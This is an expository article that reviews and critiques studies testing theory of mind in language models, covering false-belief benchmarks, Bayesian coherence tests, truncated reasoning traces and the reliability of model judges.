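In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues published a similar test of newer models: Claude with reasoning on and off, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles because the models' training data may have included his originals. The results cover seven alterations with two questions each. A correct answer with correct reasoning scored 1. Reasoning that came close scored 0.5, as did an answer that the model corrected when asked why. The table shows the average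 score across the two questions for each alteration.

| Alteration | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box with a false label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Character cannot read | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A friend reveals the contents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Character wrote the label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
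| Object moved between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Object on the containers, not in them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A phone call reveals the move | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Every model did far better than GPT-3.5 had on Ullman's versions, and all four reasoning models beat Claude without reasoning. The comparison between Claude with and without reasoning is the most informative, because it comes closest to changing only the reasoning. The reasoning version scored 0.21 higher across four alterations and did better on each one. This suggests that reasoning helps, but if the two versions were equally good, the same version would still do better on all four about one time in eight by chance.

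No model solved the two alterations in which the character can see where the object has gone. De Haan and colleagues attributed the error about Adu's flower to the need to picture the room, and this may explain both failures, but in the second case the answer key may also be wrong. Ullman's story said that John looks around the room. The new version leaves this out, so "Adu thinks the flower is on the …" could reasonably refer to the moment before Adu looks. Excluding these two alterations, Claude scores 1.00 with reasoning and 0.70 without it.

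Reasoning helped less on the other tests. Both versions of Claude averaged 0.95 on Strange Stories, a set of short scenes involving lies, jokes, sarcasm and similar uses of language. On the Imposing Memory test, which asks about facts and nested mental states in longer stories, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without. De Haan and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters most when a prompt is likely to distract the model, and that the Strange Stories give the model few opportunities for error.

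De Haan and colleagues attribute the gains to a training method that rewards a model for answers a program can verify. Drawing on earlier research, they argue that this method makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, rather than giving it new abilities. Claude's behaviour without reasoning fits this account. It got the mislabelled shoe box wrong but corrected itself when asked why, so it could evidently solve the problem, though not reliably. Claude with its reasoning switched off is not a base model, however. A stronger test would give a reasoning model and its base model many attempts at each question. If the account is right, the base model should eventually solve the same questions as the reasoning model. De Haan and colleagues propose this test for future work and say that their own study cannot measure the size of the effect.

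For larger samples they turned to benchmark results that Hyunwoo Kim and others had published in 2025, which include ParaphrasedToMi.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44.5% | 70.0% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
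| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The reasoning models have higher averages, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort look partly like a model that always names the old location, which would score 100% in the first column (false beliefs) and 0% in the second (true beliefs). More effort made o3-mini much better when the character had missed the move and much worse when the character knew about it, so its average did not change. Going from low to high effort raised o1's true-belief score from 37% to 49% and lowered its false-belief score by only 1.5 points. De Haan and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models are more robust therefore has reasonable support for false-belief stories but much weaker support for stories in which the character knows the truth.

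### When a new wording should change the answer

Some answers counted as errors on ParaphrasedToMi may be reasonable, because some of the accepted paraphrases change the meaning of the story. The paraphrases of "entered the room" include "approached the room" and "came by the room", but someone who only approached a room may not have seen what was in it. The paraphrases of "moved" include "hid", which suggests that the person wanted to keep the object from somebody. A careful reader might also answer differently after such a change.

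Changing only the nouns can have the same effect. Sclar and colleagues showed 20 people a ToMi story in which Ethan and Oliver are in the front yard, where a basket holds an object. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. According to the answer key, Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. When the object was a hat and the new container was a box, 80% of answers matched the key. When they were an apple and a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because people assumed that the pantry was in the kitchen, where Ethan could see it. A model that switched its answer between the two versions would be inconsistent by the key's standard but would agree with most people.

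The verb in the question can affect the answer. In Trott and colleagues' experiment, 613 people each completed one sentence, which began either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The odds of naming the old location were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks", so if half of people named it after "looks", about 74% would name it after "thinks". Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks" weakly implies that John is wrong, since a speaker who agreed with him could have just said where the book was.

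They found the same tendency, on average, in 41 open-weight models, and the human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Yet only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether John had seen the move, and none was as sensitive to it as people were. These models could match people's reaction to a word while doing much worse at tracking what John knew. Ullman's results for GPT-3.5 show a similar difference. The model gave the old location a probability of 99% when asked what Mark "thinks", but only 54% when asked where he "will look".

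Whether a model's answer should change with the verb depends on what the evaluator compares it with. If the standard is the story's evidence, the correct answer is the same in both versions because John's belief is the same. An evaluator who uses human judgements instead should measure how much people's answers change between the two wordings and expect the model's to change by about as much.

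## Testing whether predictions and inferences about an agent agree

A model is coherent if its predictions of what people do fit its inferences about what they believe and want. Rewording a question can't show whether a model is coherent. Linked questions like those in SimpleToM can't either, because they only test reasoning from what a character knows to what the character does, not from actions back to beliefs and wants.

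Many cognitive scientists describe theory of mind as a single causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, which people use forwards to predict actions and backwards to explain them. Inverse planning predicts actions by assuming that people weigh what they want against the effort of getting it, given what they believe. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer beliefs and desires from actions. If a language model has a causal model of people, its predictions of actions should agree with its inferences about beliefs and desires, even if its idea of people is strange.

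### Inverting a prediction

Suppose Bob is standing beside a closed box, fifty steps from a covered basket. He wants some fruit, and he believes the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. We ask a language model how likely he is to walk to the basket. It answers 0.9 if he likes only oranges, 0.2 if he likes only apples and 0.3 if he likes both.

Now we see Bob walk to the basket. According to Bayes' rule, the probability that he has a certain desire is proportional to how likely that desire made the walk, multiplied by how likely the desire was before we saw him move, which is called the prior:

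P(desire | action) ∝ P(action | desire) × P(desire)

If the three desires were equally likely beforehand, the prior makes no difference, so we add 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 to get 1.4 and divide each number by that total. In a new conversation, we tell the model that Bob walked to the basket and ask what he likes. The last two columns show invented answers from two models that made the same predictions.

| What Bob likes | Predicted chance of the walk | Implied by the predictions | Model A's direct answer | Model B's direct answer |
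|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only oranges | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Only apples | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Model A's inferences roughly fit its predictions. Model B infers that Bob probably likes only apples, although it predicted that someone who likes only apples would rarely make the walk.

### GPT-4o in two equivalent worlds

Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*. The example is set in their ContainerWorld, where each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character has a belief about each container, which may be false, and likes at least one of the fruits. This gives 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires. For each one, the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the character's action. They then gave it the action and asked it to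 infer the character's desires, beliefs or both.

MovieWorld has the same structure, but Alex is at a foreign film festival and must choose between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and the wait replaces the walk.

Muchovej and colleagues calculated two scores. For the Bayesian score, they inverted GPT-4o's predictions with Bayes' rule and correlated the results with its direct answers. For the validity score, which is looser, they checked whether GPT-4o predicted the observed action when given each inferred mental state. In the example, "only oranges" would be a valid explanation of Bob's walk, since the model gave the walk a 0.9 chance under that mental state, but "both" would not.

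In ContainerWorld, the Bayesian score showed no positive correlation for any of the three kinds of inference. The table gives the other results. Some come from a later version of the study, *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026), and from their 2025 draft of it.

| What GPT-4o inferred | Bayesian score, MovieWorld | Validity, MovieWorld | Validity, ContainerWorld | Correlation between the two worlds |
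|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | 0.57 | 83.5% | 57.6% | 0.18 |
| Beliefs | 0.03 | 81.1% | 77.6% | 0.78 |
| Both together | 0.13 | 88.9% | 55.6% | 0.39 |

The 0.13 must be treated with caution, because the printed confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.12 and so excludes it.

The later version also compares GPT-4o's predictions with those of a rule-based program that weighs beliefs, desires and costs as a sensible person would. They agreed 87% of the time in ContainerWorld but only 60% in MovieWorld, and GPT-4o's predictions in the two worlds had a correlation of 0.48. (This version uses "coherence" for agreement with sensible rules and "consistency" for what is called coherence here.)

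Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences and that it lacks a theory of mind. In both versions, they tested only the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. They expect other models to fail in the same way, but nobody appears to have published a replication on a newer model.

### How a coherent model could fail

The Bayesian score depends on the prior. In the first version's formula for desires, Muchovej and colleagues multiply the prediction by a term labelled "prior" that covers only the character's beliefs and the contents of the containers. Because this term is the same for every desire, the calculation appears to treat all desires as equally likely beforehand. The later version's formula includes a prior for the inferred state, but the paper doesn't give its value.

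A language model's priors may reasonably reflect an assumption that most people like both fruits, for example 0.1 for only oranges, 0.1 for only apples and 0.8 for both. After Bob walks to the basket, its probabilities should be 0.26, 0.06 and 0.69. These follow exactly from its priors and predictions, but their correlation with the probabilities computed from equal priors is −0.07. Including the case where Bob stays at the box raises the correlation to only 0.23. Even Model B's answers would be coherent if its prior that Bob likes only apples had been 0.77.

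Something similar may have happened with beliefs. The questions told GPT-4o what the containers or films really were. If it assumed that people's beliefs are usually true, it would have leaned towards the real contents in both worlds, while the equal-prior calculation would not. That would help explain why its belief inferences matched well between the worlds (0.78) but poorly with its own predictions (0.03).

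An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking the model what Bob likes both before and after he moves. In the model's predictions, the walk is three times as likely if Bob likes only oranges as it is if he likes both, so seeing the walk should triple the odds of "only oranges" against "both". The odds should go from 1 to 3 with equal priors, and from 0.125 to 0.375 with the priors of 0.1 and 0.8. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduces a score based on this idea, which measures the correlation between expected and observed updates, and finds that larger and more capable models score higher. That result concerns propositions in general. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the score to beliefs about an opponent's hidden cards, but calculates the expected updates from the opponent's actual tendencies. To test coherence, an evaluator would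 calculate them from the model's own predictions of the opponent instead.

The validity score doesn't need a prior, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what a poor model would get. The questions come in pairs that differ only in the action. A model that ignores the action gives the same answer to both questions, and that answer can reproduce only one of the two actions, so the model scores 50%. In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o scores barely above 50% for desires and for joint inferences, and its joint score of 55.6% represents ten of only 18 questions. In MovieWorld it scores 81% to 89%, which suggests that its inferences and predictions were related there.

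A score of 100% isn't always possible either. If Bob believes that the box beside him holds both fruits, he has no reason to cross the room, so no desire would explain his doing so. Under the rules of the human-like program, five of the nine combinations of beliefs include an action that no desire would explain, so a perfectly coherent reasoner could score at most 72% on desires. Muchovej and colleagues may have left these questions out, since no whole number of correct answers out of 162 gives 57.6%. In that case, a model that ignored the action would score about 69%, which is better than GPT-4o did.

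Some of the printed prompts raise further doubts. In MovieWorld, the prediction question asks which screening Alex "should" go to. This sounds like a request for advice, and good advice depends on what the films really are, not on what Alex believes. The printed examples of joint questions leave out the action, although the template includes it. If GPT-4o received them in that form, we can't use the joint results to judge how well it makes inferences from actions.

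The probabilities also may not represent what GPT-4o would conclude. Muchovej and colleagues made it answer immediately in a fixed format and read the probabilities from its next token (a word or part of a word). A model may give "basket" the higher probability at that moment but answer "box" after working through the story. A smaller problem, which they acknowledge, is that their method overestimates the probability of words made of several tokens, such as "dislikes". The method also can't be used on models that don't provide token probabilities, such as Claude 3.5.

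An evaluator could instead let the model reason, ask the same question in 100 fresh conversations and count the answers. If 64 of them were "only oranges", the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. Whichever method the evaluator uses, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) recommends checking that a model's probabilities fit together before treating them as the output of Bayes' rule. If a model assigns a 0.6 chance to Bob liking only oranges in one conversation, and a 0.6 chance to him liking only apples in another, no single set of beliefs could produce both answers.

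### Forward and backward questions in BigToM

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced BigToM, a benchmark with forward and backward questions about the same stories. The researchers wrote a causal template in which perceptions lead to beliefs, and beliefs and desires lead to actions. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, and the researchers assembled 5,000 test items from the results.

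In one story, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The forward questions state whether Noor saw the swap and ask what she believes or will do. The backward question states what she did and asks what she believes. If she goes back to the fridge for oat milk, the correct answer is that she believes the pitcher holds almond milk. If she makes the latte from the pitcher, the correct answer is that she believes it holds oat milk.

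The table gives GPT-4's accuracy without any examples in the prompt and without the sentence stating Noor's original belief. A story counts in the last column only if GPT-4 got both versions right.

| Question | Noor knows about the swap | Noor doesn't know | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, to belief | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Forward, to action | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| Backward, to belief | 86% | 53% | 40% |

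According to the backward row, GPT-4 got only the first version right in 46% of stories and only the second in 13%. Because the two versions have opposite answers, getting exactly one right means giving the same answer twice. So in 59% of stories, GPT-4 attributed the same belief to Noor whichever action she took. When the story also stated Noor's original belief, the figure was again 59%, but most of the repeated answers were now "oat milk". GPT-4 seems to have chosen a belief from the rest of the story and given too little weight to the action.

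People also found the backward questions hard, with 82% accuracy on the first version and 72% on the second. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether Noor noticed the swap. The answer again depends on a prior, here about how often baristas notice such things, but BigToM accepts only one answer. Someone who made a different assumption could reason coherently and still be marked wrong.

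Newer models score much higher on part of BigToM. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), the source of the reasoning-model results on ParaphrasedToMi, reports 98% for GPT-4o. However, the researchers had people re-annotate 600 items and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. This removed faulty stories, but probably also many backward questions, on which people disagree most.

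### Making the model weigh its hypotheses

Kim and colleagues' own method, thought tracing, infers what a character is thinking from how well each possible thought predicts his actions. A language model first splits a story into the character's actions and the events around him, and works out what he perceived. It then writes four hypotheses about what he is thinking, gives them equal weights, and updates them as the story goes on. Each time the character acts, the model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, and these ratings become the new weights. If a few hypotheses dominate, the program draws a new set of four in proportion to the weights, so that hypotheses with high weights are copied and those with low weights tend to disappear. At the end, the model summarises the weighted hypotheses and uses the summary to answer questions.

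For the ratings, Kim and colleagues had the model choose one of six options, ranging from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". They found that this worked better than token probabilities, which is another reason to doubt that token probabilities are the best measure of what GPT-4o would predict.

The method only approximates Bayes' rule. In the printed formula, each hypothesis's weight depends only on the latest action. Suppose one hypothesis makes the first action 90% likely and the second 30% likely, and another makes the first 30% likely and the second 90% likely. Bayes' rule would leave them equally probable, but the formula gives the second hypothesis 75% of the weight unless the program redraws its set of hypotheses between the two actions.

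Thought tracing raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ParaphrasedToMi from 59.5% to 76.0%, compared with 67.0% for chain-of-thought prompting. Most of the gain seems to come from the forward part. Accuracy fell by 16.2 points when Kim and colleagues removed the step that works out what the character perceived, but by only 4.2 points when they gave all hypotheses equal weight throughout.

The models also made a systematic error when inferring goals from actions. In stories from MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching a house, a character may come across the same object several times and keep searching. The models often inferred that he was looking for that object. But someone who wanted it would have picked it up, so continuing to search is strong evidence against that inference.

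*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) instead uses a conventional program for the inversion. A language model supplies the hypotheses and the likelihood of each action, and the program applies Bayes' rule. This combination outperformed the same models working alone or with chain-of-thought prompting, even when the models were small. Because the program computes the inferences from the predictions, the two agree by construction, so their agreement is not evidence about the language model. An evaluator can still compare the combined system's inferences with the model's direct answers.

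### Simulated actions and their effects

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested coherence more loosely, by checking whether the effects of a simulated action make sense. They ran 200 short simulations in Concordia, a framework in which a language model plays both the characters and a "Game Master" that decides what happens. In one, a speaker asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the listener knows about the handle, the question is a request, and he should explain that the window won't open. If both know about it, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is probably asking whether the window can still be opened.

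The model, GPT-4o-mini (called GPT-4 in the abstract), often chose the wrong action for the listener, and stating the characters' beliefs about each other made no clear difference. The Game Master then described the effects of each action, and the same model rated how well those effects fitted the action and the scenario. The highest average rating was 2.11 out of 5.

This is weak evidence about whether the model's predictions and inferences agree, because nobody asked it to infer a belief from an action. The model also graded its own work, which Lombardi and Lenci recognise as a risk of circular reasoning, although two annotators checked the ratings. Part of the problem may lie in Concordia, where the Game Master condensed each event into a short statement before working out its effects. In one published example, the summary left out the belief that the effect was supposed to fit, so the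 model no longer had it to work from.

### Coherent and still wrong

The main advantage of comparing predictions with inferences is that the evaluator doesn't have to treat human answers as correct. Muchovej and colleagues note that children, adults and other primates seem to have different theories of mind, and a language model might have yet another. Such a model would score poorly on an ordinary benchmark, but this test could show that its answers follow from one unusual set of principles. It could also reveal that a model has learned typical human answers to each question separately.

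But a model can be coherent and badly wrong. In the story of Alice and Bob, a model that assumes people always know where things are would predict that Bob will go to the basket. If it saw someone go to the basket, it would infer that he believes the ball is there. These answers agree, but the prediction is wrong because Bob never saw the ball being moved. A model could also give every action a probability of one half, whatever the agent believes. Seeing an action would then never change its inferences about the agent, as Bayes' rule requires, but the model would be useless for understanding people.

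It is also unclear how coherent people are on these tasks. Muchovej and colleagues expected anything with a theory of mind to score at or near the maximum, but they report no human results for either world. People might well fall short too, given how they did on BigToM's backward questions. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore include a human group. They should also score the predictions against the story's evidence, which would catch the model whose answers treat Bob as knowing everything.

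## Judging written reasoning traces

A program can mark one-word answers and lists of beliefs, but scoring a reasoning trace requires reading prose. When there are thousands of traces, evaluators usually use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The evaluator first collects the traces, checks that they are complete and splits them into separate claims. The judge then scores the claims against a rubric, a written set of criteria, without seeing the answer. Finally, people score a sample of the same traces to show how reliable the judge is.

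### Getting the whole trace

Researchers use the word "trace" for several different texts. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read everything it wrote before it answered. The developer of a closed model may show only a summary, or nothing. Some evaluators tell the model to put its reasoning in one field of its reply and its answer in another. A reasoning model may finish its hidden reasoning before it fills in the reasoning field, which then holds an explanation written afterwards. An evaluator shouldn't compare one model's full trace with a summary of another's, because a step missing from the summary may have been in the full trace.

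A trace can be incomplete because evaluators usually cap the length of a reply. A model that reaches the cap while it is still reasoning gives no answer, and the scoring program normally counts this as an error. Most model interfaces report why a reply ended, so evaluators can count the replies that hit the cap and look at them separately.

Truncation may explain a result in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. The researchers plotted the length of DeepSeek-R1's replies on HiToM, the benchmark with beliefs up to the fourth order, and found that errors clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. They concluded that prolonged reasoning makes models fail, but they had also capped replies at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so a reply that hit the cap would be about 8,000 characters long, which is where the errors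 start to cluster.

Another of their experiments also suggests that truncation may have lowered scores. When they stopped the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its accuracy on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. They took this as evidence that models should think less, but the intervention also guaranteed an answer, which a cut-off reply lacks. Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM with a limit of 2,000 tokens, almost the same as the output cap, so thinking less could hardly explain any benefit there. Truncation could also explain why o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest, if the cap included its hidden reasoning.

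This is still a conjecture. Counting the replies that hit the cap, or repeating the test with a much higher one, would settle it.

Even if no replies were cut off, longer traces may fail more often because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 got 98.8% of HiToM's factual questions right but only 19.6% of the fourth-order ones, and its long, wrong replies were concentrated on the higher orders. An evaluator could control for difficulty by asking the same question many times and checking whether the longer traces still end in wrong answers more often.

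### Traces that work backwards from the options

HiToM offers 15 possible answers to each question. When the researchers removed them and asked for the answer directly, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. In the traces the researchers read, models given the options tended to go back and forth looking for reasons to choose one, while models without them worked through the story in order. The researchers concluded that reasoning models often match options instead of deducing the answer.

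The cap on reply length may have contributed here too, since a trace that considers 15 options is likely to be longer. If DeepSeek-R1 finished every reply when it had no options, cutting off about one in five of its replies with options would be enough to lower its accuracy from 69.1% to 54.9%. The traces are therefore better evidence of option matching than the gain in accuracy is, though the researchers print only a few of them.

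A model sometimes has good reason to look at the answer options while reasoning. The researchers also tried hiding the options until the model had finished thinking, which helped on HiToM but not on ToMBench or ToMATO, a benchmark of conversations between role-playing models. One ToMBench question asks why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang. This has many sensible answers, and a model that settles on one before seeing the options may pick one that isn't listed. So a judge shouldn't mark a trace down just for discussing the options, but should check whether the model tests each one against the story or chooses the one that sounds most plausible.

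### Dividing a trace into claims

Suppose a model writes this about Alice, Bob and the ball: "Bob saw Alice put the ball in the box, then left before she moved it to the basket. He thinks Alice believes it is in the basket. But he last saw it in the box, so he believes it is there and will look there." A judge who gives one overall mark may well pass this trace, because it reads smoothly and ends correctly. Judging each sentence separately exposes the mistake in the second one, since Bob doesn't know that Alice moved the ball and so has no reason to think she believes it is in the basket.

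| Claim | Does the story support it? | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob saw Alice put the ball in the box | Yes | Yes |
| Bob left before she moved it | Yes | Yes |
| Alice moved it to the basket | Yes | No |
| Bob believes that Alice believes it is in the basket | No | No |
| Bob believes it is in the box | Yes | Yes |

Four of the five claims are right, including all three that the answer depends on. A trace that gets Bob's own belief wrong could also be "80% correct", so the evaluator should score the claims that the answer depends on separately from the others. The evaluator should also label any claim that the model considers and then rejects.

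A list of error types makes the results more useful. In *To Think or Not To Think*, the researchers read incorrect answers' traces by hand and identified five types, apart from option matching:

- relying on something that isn't in the story
- losing track of events or of who saw them
- answering from the wrong person's point of view
- treating what a character says as fact
- applying general knowledge that doesn't fit the story

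The false claim about Bob is an error of viewpoint. But the analysis covers only the traces of wrong answers, so it can't show how often a correct answer comes with such an error.

### A word game with a judge

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues at Google (2026) had a judge examine the reasoning behind successful answers. Their test is a game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST). A Schelling point is a choice that people who can't communicate are likely to agree on because it stands out. In EAST, two copies of the same model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if both choose the same word. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The expected choice depends on who knows the other player's profession.

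| Condition | Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Both players | stitches | It suits both professions |
| Asymmetric | Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't take tailoring into account, and the tailor knows this |
| Zero knowledge | Neither player | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

In every condition, both players are told who knows what. Each model played one game for every combination of ten profession pairs, three conditions and three prompts, which makes 90 games per model and 1,260 for all 14 models. The model was asked only for a word in one prompt, to think step by step in another, and to think about what each player knew in the third. Ten of the models are Google's own: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and eight models from the Gemma series. The other four are small versions of Llama, Mistral,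 Qwen and DeepSeek-R1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best. Its two copies agreed on the expected word almost every time in the symmetric and asymmetric games, but had trouble in the zero-knowledge games unless the prompt told them to think about the other player. Most models scored only 20% to 30% in the asymmetric games. In the zero-knowledge games, they scored 10% to 30% with the most helpful prompt and close to zero with the other prompts.

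Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word 6% of the time. But each combination of model, condition and prompt has only ten games, so a score of 30% means three successes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. Two of the ten scenarios are also nearly identical, both pairing a tailor with a surgeon in almost the same words.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge. It gave each trace the highest of four levels that appeared anywhere in it.

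| Level | What the model reasons about | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Only the words, or nothing in particular | "Stitches" fits both sewing and surgery |
| Behavioural | What the partner will do | The surgeon will pick "scalpel" |
| Other-directed | What the partner knows or thinks | The surgeon doesn't know that I am a tailor |
| Recursive | What the partner thinks about the player's own mind | The surgeon knows that I know her profession |

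For the two highest levels, the judge also decided whether the reasoning agreed with the information in the prompt. Rocca and colleagues call this coherence, which differs from the agreement between predictions and inferences discussed earlier. In games where the players failed to match, the judge looked for three kinds of error. Errors of identity and meaning include inventing a profession or making a far-fetched link between a word and a job. Errors about knowledge include claiming that the partner knows something described as hidden in the prompt. Errors of strategy include trying to be original, or assuming that a word from one's own profession is the obvious choice for everyone.

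Weaker models often contradicted the prompt when they reasoned about the other player's mind. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B were consistently coherent. In failed asymmetric games, the most common problem was that the model misstated or ignored what its partner knew. In failed zero-knowledge games, it was that the model chose the word for its own profession as though its partner would do the same. In many failed games, the model also described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose a word that didn't match its partner's.

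### Who checked the judge

Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the scenarios, played the game, ranked first and judged the reasoning. Its ranking doesn't depend on its judgments, because a program can count matching words. But the scenarios may favour it because they rely on its own associations. For example, it chose "server" as the word shared by a chef and a software engineer, and "school" as the one shared by a marine biologist and a maths teacher. Rocca and colleagues have not yet verified these associations or tested people on the game. The finding that Gemini reasons coherently is more doubtful, because Gemini graded its own traces.

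Four of the researchers jointly annotated ten traces and put them in the judge's prompt as worked examples. They say their own inspection suggests the judge is highly reliable, but they didn't measure its agreement with people and list this as future work. The ten traces can't be used to measure that agreement, because the judge's prompt includes the correct annotations. Eight of them also come from the same pairing of tailor and surgeon.

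The examples may even lead the judge to rely on the answer. The judge's prompt includes the word the model chose and a label showing whose profession the word fits. Seven of the ten examples have a verdict on coherence. Both coherent traces end in the expected word, and four of the five incoherent ones end in a different word. A judge could match six of the seven verdicts by checking only the answer.

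In the remaining example, a tailor in the asymmetric condition chooses "scalpel", the expected word, but gives the muddled reason that precision is important in both professions. The researchers rightly marked this reasoning as incoherent. Evaluators most need to find traces like this, but a judge influenced by the answer is likely to miss them.

The researchers also use "coherent" loosely in their examples. In one symmetric game, the surgeon chooses "scalpel" and remarks that the tailor knows her profession. Her remark is true, but the researchers marked the trace incoherent because she ignored the better choice of "stitches", which is a mistake in strategy rather than in tracking knowledge. In a zero-knowledge game, a tailor claims, without support from the prompt, that the other player is also a tailor. The coherence check doesn't apply to this trace because the researchers classified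 it as reasoning only about behaviour. An evaluator could avoid both problems by checking every claim about knowledge, whatever the level of the trace, and scoring the strategy separately.

### A judge that knows the right option

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used a judge from a different company than the models being scored. Its benchmark comes from real conversations, including counselling sessions. A model receives a profile of a speaker's mental state (belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge and trust) without the earlier conversation, and must choose which of four continuations fits the profile. On the counselling questions, Gemini 3 Pro was right 83% of the time and GPT-5 only 15%, worse than guessing.

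Yadav and colleagues compared the two models' reasoning by having Claude Opus 4.8 score 50 pairs of traces, one from each model, without telling it which model wrote which. Each trace could earn up to two points on each of four criteria.

| Criterion | What earns two points | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute coverage | Referring to at least four of the six parts of the profile | 1.92 | 1.42 |
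| Elimination specificity | Rejecting each option because it conflicts with a particular part | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Consistency verification | Checking the chosen option against most or all of the profile before concluding | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| Surface versus structural language | Arguing from logical fit with the profile, not from similar topics | 1.62 | 0.96 |
| Total out of 8 | | 6.02 | 3.88 |

Gemini's lead is statistically significant on all four criteria, but the judge's instructions may have biased the scores. The instructions included the correct option, so that the judge could assess whether the model's checks were sound, but told it to ignore whether the final answer was correct. Seeing the correct option may lead a judge to rate the arguments for it more highly and look harder for gaps in the arguments for the others. That would favour Gemini, which was right far more often.

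If the judge favors traces that reach the right option, Gemini's lead of 2.14 points could look larger than it is, but this bias probably doesn't account for all of it. Suppose the 50 questions were typical of the full set, so Gemini was right 68 percentage points more often. Giving every trace that reached the right option an extra half point would then increase Gemini's lead by 0.34 points. To explain the whole lead, the judge would have to give each of those traces an extra 3.1 points out of eight.

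The way the researchers prepared the traces raises further doubts. Five of GPT-5's traces were about unrelated content instead of the profile. If all five scored zero, GPT-5's other traces averaged 4.3, which would reduce the lead to about 1.7 points. Another model had masked references to the options, which makes it harder to see which option a model is rejecting and why.

The Gemini traces that Yadav and colleagues print also leave out the last five sentences, because those sentences tended to give away the answer. If the judge was given traces cut the same way, its scores may not account for some final checks, and short traces would have lost a larger share of their reasoning. Yadav and colleagues don't say whether the traces were complete or summaries from the developers, and they report no human scores for comparison.

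An evaluator can measure this kind of bias by giving the judge the same trace twice, once with the right option labelled as correct and once with a wrong option labelled as correct. The score shouldn't change. It is simpler to hide the answer key altogether, since the judge can check the claims about Alice and Bob using only the story and perhaps the reference beliefs.

### Rewarding length and the right vocabulary

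Even a judge that follows its rubric perfectly can give misleading scores. Suppose a model writes, "Bob left before Alice moved the ball, so he believes it is in the box and will look there." This reasoning is all the answer requires, but it covers too little of a six-part profile to earn two points for attribute coverage. The model could earn both points by adding that Bob wants to play, feels relaxed and trusts Alice, though none of these details helps answer the question.

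EAST's levels have a similar weakness. The muddled trace about precision counts as reasoning about the partner's mind only because it contains the phrase "shared understanding". In their note, the researchers call the phrase "ill-placed" but accept it. Scoring each trace by the highest level found anywhere in it also favours long traces. If each sentence had a 5% chance of containing a recursive remark, a five-sentence trace would reach the top level 23% of the time and a twenty-sentence trace 64%, even if the reasoning were no better.

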